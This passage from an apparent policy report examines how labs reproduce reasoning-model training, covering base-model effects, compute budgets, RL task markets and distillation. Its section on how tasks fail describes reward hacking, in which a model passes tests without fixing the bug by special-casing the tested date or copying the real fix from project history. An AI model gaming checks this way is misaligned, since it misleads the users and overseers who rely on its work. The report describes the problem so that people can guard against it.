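A recipe can also fail because the team applies it to a different base model. In "Spurious Rewards" (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Models from the Llama and OLMo 2 families improved little or got worse.

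Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must come from something already in the model. Researchers disagree about what that is. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which can strengthen the model's existing habits, in this case solving problems in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

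Others suspect memorisation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test, which fits this explanation. But *Checking the Checkers* notes that some non-Qwen models improved too, and treats the question as open.

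*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the role of the base model more cleanly. It compares two saved copies of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training, after nearly 3.9 trillion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens later. Both copies trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards but ended up with different results, so a small difference in earlier training was enough to change how the model responded to reinforcement learning.

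A large gain on a Qwen model and an old benchmark is weak evidence that a team's recipe works. Many of the reproductions used Qwen models, including those of Liu and colleagues in Singapore and ByteDance's own. This is less of a problem for ByteDance's result, which compares its recipe with plain GRPO on the same base model, so any advantage from Qwen applies to both runs.

DeepSeek had trouble with base models too. The expanded *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and that the method began to work at 32 billion and above. It recommends that other researchers use large models. But DeepSeek later ran the same kind of training on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version, so what a model learned in pre-training evidently matters as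 well as its size.

This matters most for countries that want models in their own languages. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, a study from the South Korean research institute ETRI, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to three open-weight models and tested them on mathematics problems in Korean. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B improved by only 0.2 to 1.4 points, and Qwen3-8B by 2.7 to 3.4. Reinforcement learning worked better when the team first trained the models to connect Korean questions with reasoning they could already do in English. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to make the data for that step. A Korean laboratory that copied only the published reinforcement learning method would have gained little.

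### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can add abilities to a base model or only bring out those it already has. If it can add abilities, a good recipe could make up for some weaknesses in the base model. Otherwise, pre-training sets the limit, and even a complete recipe is of little use to a country without a strong base model.

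One way to test this is to give the base and trained models many attempts at each problem. If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the trained model should do better on a single attempt, but the base model should catch up when both have hundreds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran this comparison after training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that the trained model did better on one attempt but solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 1,024 attempts at each. On BoxNet, however, a task the base model could rarely solve, training raised Qwen's success rate on one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

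Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 answers per question from each model. The trained Qwen model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 against 3.24 for the base model. Yet 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses once in 100 answers would be missing from a sample of 16 about 85% of the time. In the researchers' theory, both the gains and the losses come from changes in how often the model picks strategies it already has.

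*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that this limit is not fixed. In a small, controlled setting, it finds that a model can learn behaviour almost absent from the base model if the reward is accurate and detailed enough. R1-Zero's reward was much sparser, since it depended on the final answer and the format. For the kind of training DeepSeek published, the evidence therefore suggests that the base model sets most of the limit, at least in mathematics. That may not hold for newer methods with more detailed rewards.

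A recipe can also have different side effects on different base models. After identical mathematics training, the performance of the Qwen and Gemma models moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. A team that applies a recipe to its own base model will have to repeat much of the testing.

### How much later publications have filled in

Much of what the first version of the R1 paper left out is now public. ByteDance published code, data and settings in March 2025, and DeepSeek later published many of its own settings. MiniMax described its rounding fix, and Mistral in France published a report on how it trained Magistral. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues presented ScaleRL, which they assembled entirely from methods that others had already described.

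If missing details were the main obstacle to matching R1, that obstacle should have shrunk greatly by the end of 2025. Developers in seven countries released reasoning models within a year of o1-preview, which is consistent with this. Missing details probably delayed developers trying to match R1 by months rather than years.

The published record is less useful than it looks, because settings that work for one team may fail for another. GSPO, a published alternative to GRPO, came with a recommended clipping value that was a small multiple of about 0.0001. Khatri and colleagues found that this scale worked poorly and needed values roughly ten times as large or more. Some of their GSPO runs also collapsed partway through, and they looked for a bug but found none. ByteDance's method of replacing uninformative questions slowed down the system Khatri's team used, so they had to use a substitute.

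Their own publication also has gaps. The code they released is for fitting the curves, and they describe the initial fine-tuning data only as a curated mix of reasoning traces. They also observe that reports such as Mistral's and MiniMax's describe a recipe without extensive experiments showing why its choices are better than the alternatives. A reader with a different base model therefore cannot tell which choices to keep.

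Most of this work also concerns math and code problems whose answers a program can check. Khatri and colleagues leave training for agents and for tasks with several rounds of interaction to future studies. Missing details are therefore a more plausible obstacle to matching today's frontier than to matching R1, although secrecy like OpenAI's about o1 makes this hard to test.

But gaps in papers cannot explain the differences between followers, because readers in Paris, Seoul and Beijing are all missing the same details. ByteDance started with the same incomplete description as everyone else, and its first run failed too. Unlike most readers, it could run enough large experiments to find out why. In the ScaleRL study, each test that removed a single component used up to 16,000 GPU-hours. That is 74 times the 216 GPU-hours that Liu and colleagues used for their whole training run in Singapore,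 and ScaleRL's chips were two generations newer. A team with the smaller budget can apply the rounding fix after reading about it, but it could not have measured how the fix affects the ceiling.

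## Computing power

ByteDance had enough chips to keep trying until it found out why its first run failed. A laboratory needs computing power to pre-train a base model, run experiments to settle on a training recipe, and carry out the final reinforcement learning run. It can skip pre-training by starting from another developer's open-weight model, and some experiments by reading other teams' papers. The computing power a country needs therefore depends on how much of this work its laboratories do themselves.

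### What R1-Zero cost

DeepSeek's final run for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but move data more slowly. A cluster of 768 comparable chips would finish the run in 130 hours (100,000/768), or about 5.4 days. The run used 5.3 million rollouts, an average of about 68 GPU-seconds each.

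By the same percentage, pre-training took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. That would occupy the 768 chips for 145 days.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that such chips rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would cost $150,000 to $300,000 and the pre-training $4 million to $8 million. (Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $1 million was for R1, which went through further stages.) A well-funded university in almost any country could pay for the reinforcement learning. But these sums cover only the runs that worked, and are for a model from January 2025.

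### How reinforcement learning budgets have grown

OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri and colleagues. xAI increased it by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

The first increases in reinforcement learning took little compute relative to a model's total. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, so ten times as much would have raised the model's total compute by only a third. Reinforcement learning would have had to grow about 27-fold to match pre-training compute.

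At least one developer has used more compute for post-training than for pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, disclosed doing so for its model Composer 1.5, when it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning.

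Because of this growth, borrowing a base model, as Sarvam-M and K2 Think did, now saves a smaller share of the compute needed for a leading model. A team that repeats R1-Zero's run on a borrowed base avoids 96% of the total compute, but a team that did the same with Composer 1.5 would avoid less than half.

### Experiments cost more than final runs

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research compute went into final training runs, the runs that produced released models. These runs include pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. The rest of the compute was used for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

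| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Other research spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the final runs, Denain and Wu took the number of arithmetic operations behind each released model and converted it into money:

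cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. For example, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ operations. With a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 8-bit numbers and a utilisation of 25%, the formula gives 2.9 million GPU-hours. That is close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek's figures imply for R1-Zero and its base model.

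The results are uncertain because chip utilisation and prices are uncertain. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time generating rollouts. For reinforcement learning, their text gives 5% to 20% and their appendix 1% to 10%. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6% to 24%. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share for final runs may be lower than 12.3%.

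Even with these margins, final runs took less than half of the budget at all three companies. This could help a country that can afford only the final run. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a follower that learns the answer from others can copy the result for a fraction of the price. If followers are doing this, they should be spending a larger share of their budgets on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to be, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

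Laboratories need to budget for more than the final run. MiniMax and Z.ai could read everything that OpenAI, DeepSeek and others had published, and they still spent $3 to $7 on other research for each dollar spent on final runs. Khatri and colleagues built ScaleRL entirely from known methods, yet their 100,000 GPU-hour run accounted for no more than a quarter of the study's compute. A laboratory with money for only one run also cannot recover if that run becomes unstable.

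MiniMax's $141 million a year is a more realistic price for staying close to the frontier in 2025, and many governments and large companies could pay it. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That money also pays for serving users. At that rate, OpenAI would take less than two months to spend the roughly $7.5 billion that the European Union has committed to its shared supercomputers for 2021 to 2027, a figure reported in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025).

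### Where the chips are

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak speed relative to an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% in all other countries combined. The estimate relies on customs records, which work well because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models.

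Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. This implies that China had about 2 million, or 10% of the world's 20 million. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at that date, nearly as much computing power as all of China.

The Chinese figure is still the least certain. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Customs records can also place chips in the wrong country. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

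China cannot soon make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A tradition of scientific supercomputing has not helped other countries much. In May 2025, Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters, according to Epoch AI, because large technology companies, most of them American, had outbuilt public computing centres. Bianchini and colleagues find that countries with more supercomputing capacity publish more breakthrough papers that combine AI and supercomputing, and that the European Union does well by this measure. They cannot tell whether the supercomputers cause the breakthroughs. But most of these papers apply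 AI to other sciences, which takes far less computing power than training a leading language model.

Training is even more concentrated than the chips. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, with data to August 2026, and splits joint projects equally between countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of this compute. The database omits many smaller models and has compute figures for only some of those it includes, but the gap is large, since other countries have 18% of computing power. Most chips outside the United States and China are evidently used for something other than training frontier models.

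### Who can rent

A laboratory can rent all its chips, and they can be in another country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai rent most of their computing power, and MiniMax rents all that it uses for research. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents are available to rent commercially. According to Epoch AI, the American rules in force in April 2026 generally allowed even Chinese companies to use chips outside China, with some restrictions.

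For a laboratory in Paris, Tokyo or Bengaluru, the practical limit is therefore money and whether cloud companies will commit large blocks of chips. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A foreign laboratory that rents at scale will therefore often depend on an American company.

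A country that prefers to build its own stock of AI chips has to keep buying them. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a purchase equal to 4% of the computing power sold in one quarter would equal only 1% of the computing power sold in a quarter 18 months later.

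### Can cleverness make up for a tenfold gap?

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether a laboratory can overcome a gap of that size by using its chips more efficiently. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A new algorithm that makes training twice as efficient for both leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, while a technique that makes only the follower three times as efficient reduces it to 3.3.

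A shortage of chips gives followers a reason to try to invent better methods, and DeepSeek's GRPO is one result. But most methods must be tested in large experiments, and some bring greater savings in larger training runs. Both favour the leader, which can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI notes that the transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models), the laws that predict gains from scale, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

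Copying a result is faster than inventing it. In 2021, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 but scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. A copier still has to complete a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. Leaders also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

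Epoch AI considers training on a stronger model's outputs (examined in the next section) the most promising of the three routes, and thinks it may narrow the gap several times over. It concludes that followers probably cannot close the whole tenfold gap, but does not rule this out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

The argument is persuasive about who leads, but followers need not be far behind. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a company with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power has as much as OpenAI had 20 months earlier. The company can also use methods that nobody knew then, so it should be less than 20 months behind. This is consistent with the lags of four to eight months measured in spring 2026. The lag will grow if the follower's computing power grows more slowly than the leader's,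 which is a real possibility for China. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap with the United States may be widening.

### Strong laboratories with few chips

DeepSeek's R1 is the obvious challenge to the argument. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times its estimate for R1, yet R1 scored only about four points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figure for o1 is speculative because it assumes that GPT-4o was the base model and that post-training added little computation. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek nearly matched o1 with about a tenth of the computation in a single training run.

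However, a single training run is a poor measure of a laboratory's disadvantage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls on chips affect individual training runs less than they affect a whole AI industry. A company short of chips can reserve most of them for one important run, but it then has fewer left for experiments, its next model and its customers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, which would be hard to explain if total computing power decided everything, though it held that place for only eight days. According to Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity but is only six to nine months ahead.

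Chinese laboratories also design their models to need less computing power. In testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Chan described how DeepSeek and Moonshot use sparse and linear attention. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones, and linear attention replaces the comparisons with a running summary. These methods save the most computing power on long texts, and reinforcement learning produces very long ones. But both companies publish their designs, so American laboratories can adopt them too.

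Careful data preparation can also save compute. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, performs comparably to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This does not show that the two models are comparable overall, and OLMo's developers also trained it partly on other models' outputs.

### Chips without strong models

The Gulf states look like clear evidence that computing power alone is not enough to produce strong models. Voronoi (2025) ranks the UAE second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, and Saudi Arabia third, with over 7 million. Yet the UAE's best model scored less than half as much as China's in spring 2026, and Saudi Arabia has no model in any of the comparisons above.

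But the ranking's totals must include planned data centres, not just working chips. The UAE's total alone exceeds all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, yet Voronoi credits the country with only about 188,000 actual chips. Chips located in a country also do not necessarily serve its own laboratories, since a foreign cloud company may own them and rent them to customers elsewhere.

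Company figures give better evidence that chips are not enough. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta owned more computing power than OpenAI rented, but used much of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. What a laboratory can do depends on how many chips it can devote to its own research. A later section describes Meta's attempt to catch up.

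The countries outside the United States and China have enough computing power to reproduce older results. If their 18% share applied to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they would have about 3.6 million between them. One per cent of that, 36,000, could in principle repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in about three hours and the pre-training of its base model in about three days. A shortage of chips cannot explain why most of these countries have not matched R1, though it may keep them from the 2026 frontier.

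## Training tasks, graders and the outputs of stronger models

A laboratory with enough chips also needs training data, and reinforcement learning cannot use the same data as pre-training. A model in pre-training learns to predict the next word of a text, so the text already contains the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a new attempt at a task, so the laboratory needs both the task and a grader that can score any attempt. The internet contains plenty of text but few graders. According to SemiAnalysis, developers have to build most tasks from scratch, so laboratories no longer draw on a common source of data as they did in pre-training.

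Tasks also become less useful as models improve. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question it always answers correctly, so a set of tasks that suits one model may be too easy for its successor. A follower that obtained a leader's tasks from last year would still need harder ones to catch up.

### From a code change to a reward

Programming tasks are in the greatest demand, and much of their raw material is public. Suppose a programmer notices that a calendar program rejects 29 February, corrects the code and adds a test that enters that date. The programmer submits the correction on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as a pull request, which is a proposed change with a description of the problem. SWE-rebench is a collection of programming tasks made automatically from pull requests, and SemiAnalysis expects the leading laboratories to do something similar.

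1. A filter keeps pull requests that the project has accepted, that describe the problem well enough, that affect more than one file and that add or change tests. The calendar correction qualifies.
2. A language model reads the project's files and writes installation instructions, including the right version of Python and the command that runs the tests.
3. The system builds a container, a sealed package that holds the code as it was before the correction, along with the software needed to run it.
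4. The system runs the tests on the old code and again on the corrected code. At least one test must fail at first, every failing test must pass after the correction, and no test that passed before may fail afterwards.
5. During training, the model receives the description and the old code and tries to fix the problem. The grader then runs the tests. If the leap-day test and all the others pass, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0.

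SWE-rebench started with about 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, about one in 21. SWE-smith, a similar project, gets more tasks from each program by planting bugs in working code, for example by removing a loop, and keeping the bugs that make at least one existing test fail. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Each rollout needs its own running copy of the container, and Moonshot's system can run more than 10,000 at once.

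Private code can supply tasks that no rival has. SemiAnalysis believes demand for it is high enough for buyers to acquire defunct startups just for their code.

### How tasks fail

A model can pass the tests without fixing the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In the calendar example, it might write code that accepts the exact date in the test but still rejects every other leap day. If the container includes the project's full history, the model can also look up the programmer's correction in a later version.

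Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered views on such problems from 18 people at environment suppliers, leading laboratories and newer, smaller ones. These people consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One founder of a supplier said that achieving this takes many rounds of checking.

Another common problem is tasks that are too hard for the model. Several of the people wanted the model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. GRPO needs at least one correct attempt in a group of rollouts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, has a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of containing one, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Hard tasks are therefore more useful to a laboratory that can run many rollouts.

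If the model's success rate on a task is zero, the task may be very hard or impossible, for instance because the description leaves out something the tests require. A laboratory can check by having a person try to solve the task without seeing the answer. One suggestion was to drop tasks once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

Even a sound test may not measure what users want. Programs that pass the same tests can differ in how easy they are to maintain, and a report or a set of slides may have no test at all. For such work, laboratories hire professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria, and a language model scores each attempt against them. The quality of the reward depends on the rubric and the model that applies it.

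A laboratory that trains on a bad task wastes computing power as well as the purchase price. Mechanize, which supplies training tasks, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task it trains on, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

### The market for environments

Barber and Denain's interviews and SemiAnalysis give the following prices, which vary widely with complexity.

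| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 for complex software work |
| A copy of a website for an agent to practise on | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| A supply contract | Often hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |
| Sole use of an environment or task | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

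OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to SemiAnalysis. At the listed price, a hundred copies cost $2 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size, and it can reuse them for later models. Total spending on environments is larger. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By mid-2026, leading laboratories were budgeting "billions", according to *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a talk by Zhan, an investor in the field. This is still much less than they spend on chips. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

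The best-known suppliers are American. Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing began by selling human-labelled data or recruiting experts, and can staff a large project quickly. SemiAnalysis also counts more than 35 newer companies, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Some of these companies hire developers overseas to copy websites, so at least some of the labour comes from outside the United States.

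After Meta absorbed much of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, several other laboratories mostly stopped buying from it so that Meta would not see which data they wanted most. Confidentiality is also one reason developers increasingly build environments themselves. Tasks made inside a company never reach the market, so laboratories trying to catch up cannot buy them.

The market does not seem to be closed to Chinese laboratories, however. SemiAnalysis thinks that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and believes that access to such environments "played a huge part" in the improvement of their 2025 models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. It cites no contract or company statement for either claim. If it is right, American suppliers have helped the United States' closest competitors, and a laboratory in Seoul or Paris should be able to buy the same environments. SemiAnalysis also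 says that Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper domestic suppliers.

Much of the training material is free. Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments and pays outsiders to add to it. The chip company Nvidia gives away NeMo Gym, a software library for building environments, and its Nemotron training datasets. A new team can start training on mathematics and code with these resources, SWE-rebench, and the mathematics questions that ByteDance and Hugging Face released.

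Free material is weakest for the kinds of task where demand is growing. Suppliers expect the most growth in office work, such as filing expenses or updating customer records, and in long tasks that involve several programs. Building these tasks requires working copies of commercial software and people who know the job. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Public tasks are also available to everyone, so they help followers reach a common standard but don't give any of them an advantage.

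### Feedback from real users

Some training data comes only from running a popular product. A programming assistant can record whether its users keep a suggested change, undo it or ask for something else. Each reaction works as a rough grade on a task that somebody needed done. SemiAnalysis credits such data with letting Cursor and Windsurf, another maker of programming tools, post-train competitive models without the resources of a large laboratory.

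Google has a similar opportunity on a much larger scale, because it can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis thought internal politics was holding the company back more than any technical barrier.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies user feedback as the first technical area in which closed laboratories can clearly pull ahead, possibly by updating models directly from live use. This is a forecast, and no one has published a measurement of how much such data adds. Still, it is plausible that the gap will grow, because a company that publishes a model's parameters does not see the requests or corrections of people who run the model on their own machines. The followers that have gained the most attention by releasing models this way have therefore missed some of this feedback.

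Large Chinese companies have user data of their own. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* considers Xiaomi's data on device use and ByteDance's video data at least as good as what Apple or Google has. Independent laboratories such as Moonshot have less user data. Developers in smaller countries probably do too, because a product can be popular at home and still have few users by American or Chinese standards.

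### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A laboratory that lacks tasks, graders or good examples can get them from a stronger model. It can train its own model to imitate the stronger model's answers, ask the stronger model for new tasks, or send its own model's rollouts to the stronger model for scoring. People now call all three distillation, though the word most often refers to imitation.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that "distillation" originally meant only training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible output. A laboratory needs access to those probabilities to do this, but it can imitate the finished text of any model it can use.

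An early project shows how few answers from a stronger model a team may need. In November 2024, two months after the release of o1-preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

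The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares these models' scores on AIME, the easier mathematics test MATH, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
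| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Imitation was remarkably effective. The distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without R1's outputs. (The comparison slightly favours distillation, because the smaller model started from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.)

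The benefit of distillation depends heavily on the test. The smallest distilled model scores 10 points lower than the largest on MATH, but 44 points lower on AIME. On GPQA, it scores only nine points above the 25% expected from random guessing. A country could make a small distilled model look close to R1 by reporting only its MATH score.

Epoch AI used results like these to estimate roughly how much computing power distillation saves. A distilled model needed several times less pre-training compute than an ordinary one to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score. Epoch AI also cites the open model OLMo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. It concludes that a severalfold saving is plausible across a broad range of abilities, but calls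 the evidence patchy.

### What distillation cannot supply

A model trained to imitate learns from its teacher's attempts, which may be very different from its own. If an agent editing a program deletes the wrong file, and its teacher never made that mistake, the training examples don't show how to recover. An agent learns this more easily by making its own mistakes and receiving a reward when it recovers. Drawing on Lambert, Epoch AI therefore expects laboratories that use distillation to also need their own environments and large-scale reinforcement learning.

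Small models also lose abilities that are hard to compress. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled from larger ones, do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a leading laboratory can limit it by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation. It describes distillation as a good way to give a model its first reasoning ability before reinforcement learning begins, but not as the main source of Chinese progress. A few thousand good examples can raise the success rate on a hard task from zero to a level where reinforcement learning works. On this view, distillation shortens the start of the process, but the laboratory still has to do the rest of the training.

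### The dispute over Chinese laboratories

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting outputs from its Claude models on a large scale, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on use in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers against rubrics |
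| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use and images |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

The requests concentrated on the skills whose tasks and graders are most expensive. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader is especially relevant because a strong model can supply rewards for work that no simple program can check. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

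Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, whereas distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion. At the same rate, Moonshot would have had about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.2 billion. MiniMax and Moonshot could therefore have improved their models noticeably. DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much about its models, unless the company collected more than Anthropic detected or also relied on other American models.

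Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, but it described its evidence only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls on chips, which the accusations help to justify. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

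Moonshot did respond to a later accusation. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that the company had used large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quickly pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee noted that Fable had come out only about two weeks before K3 (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Two weeks is far too short to pre-train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, but the timing does not rule out a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's outputs or earlier training on older Claude models.

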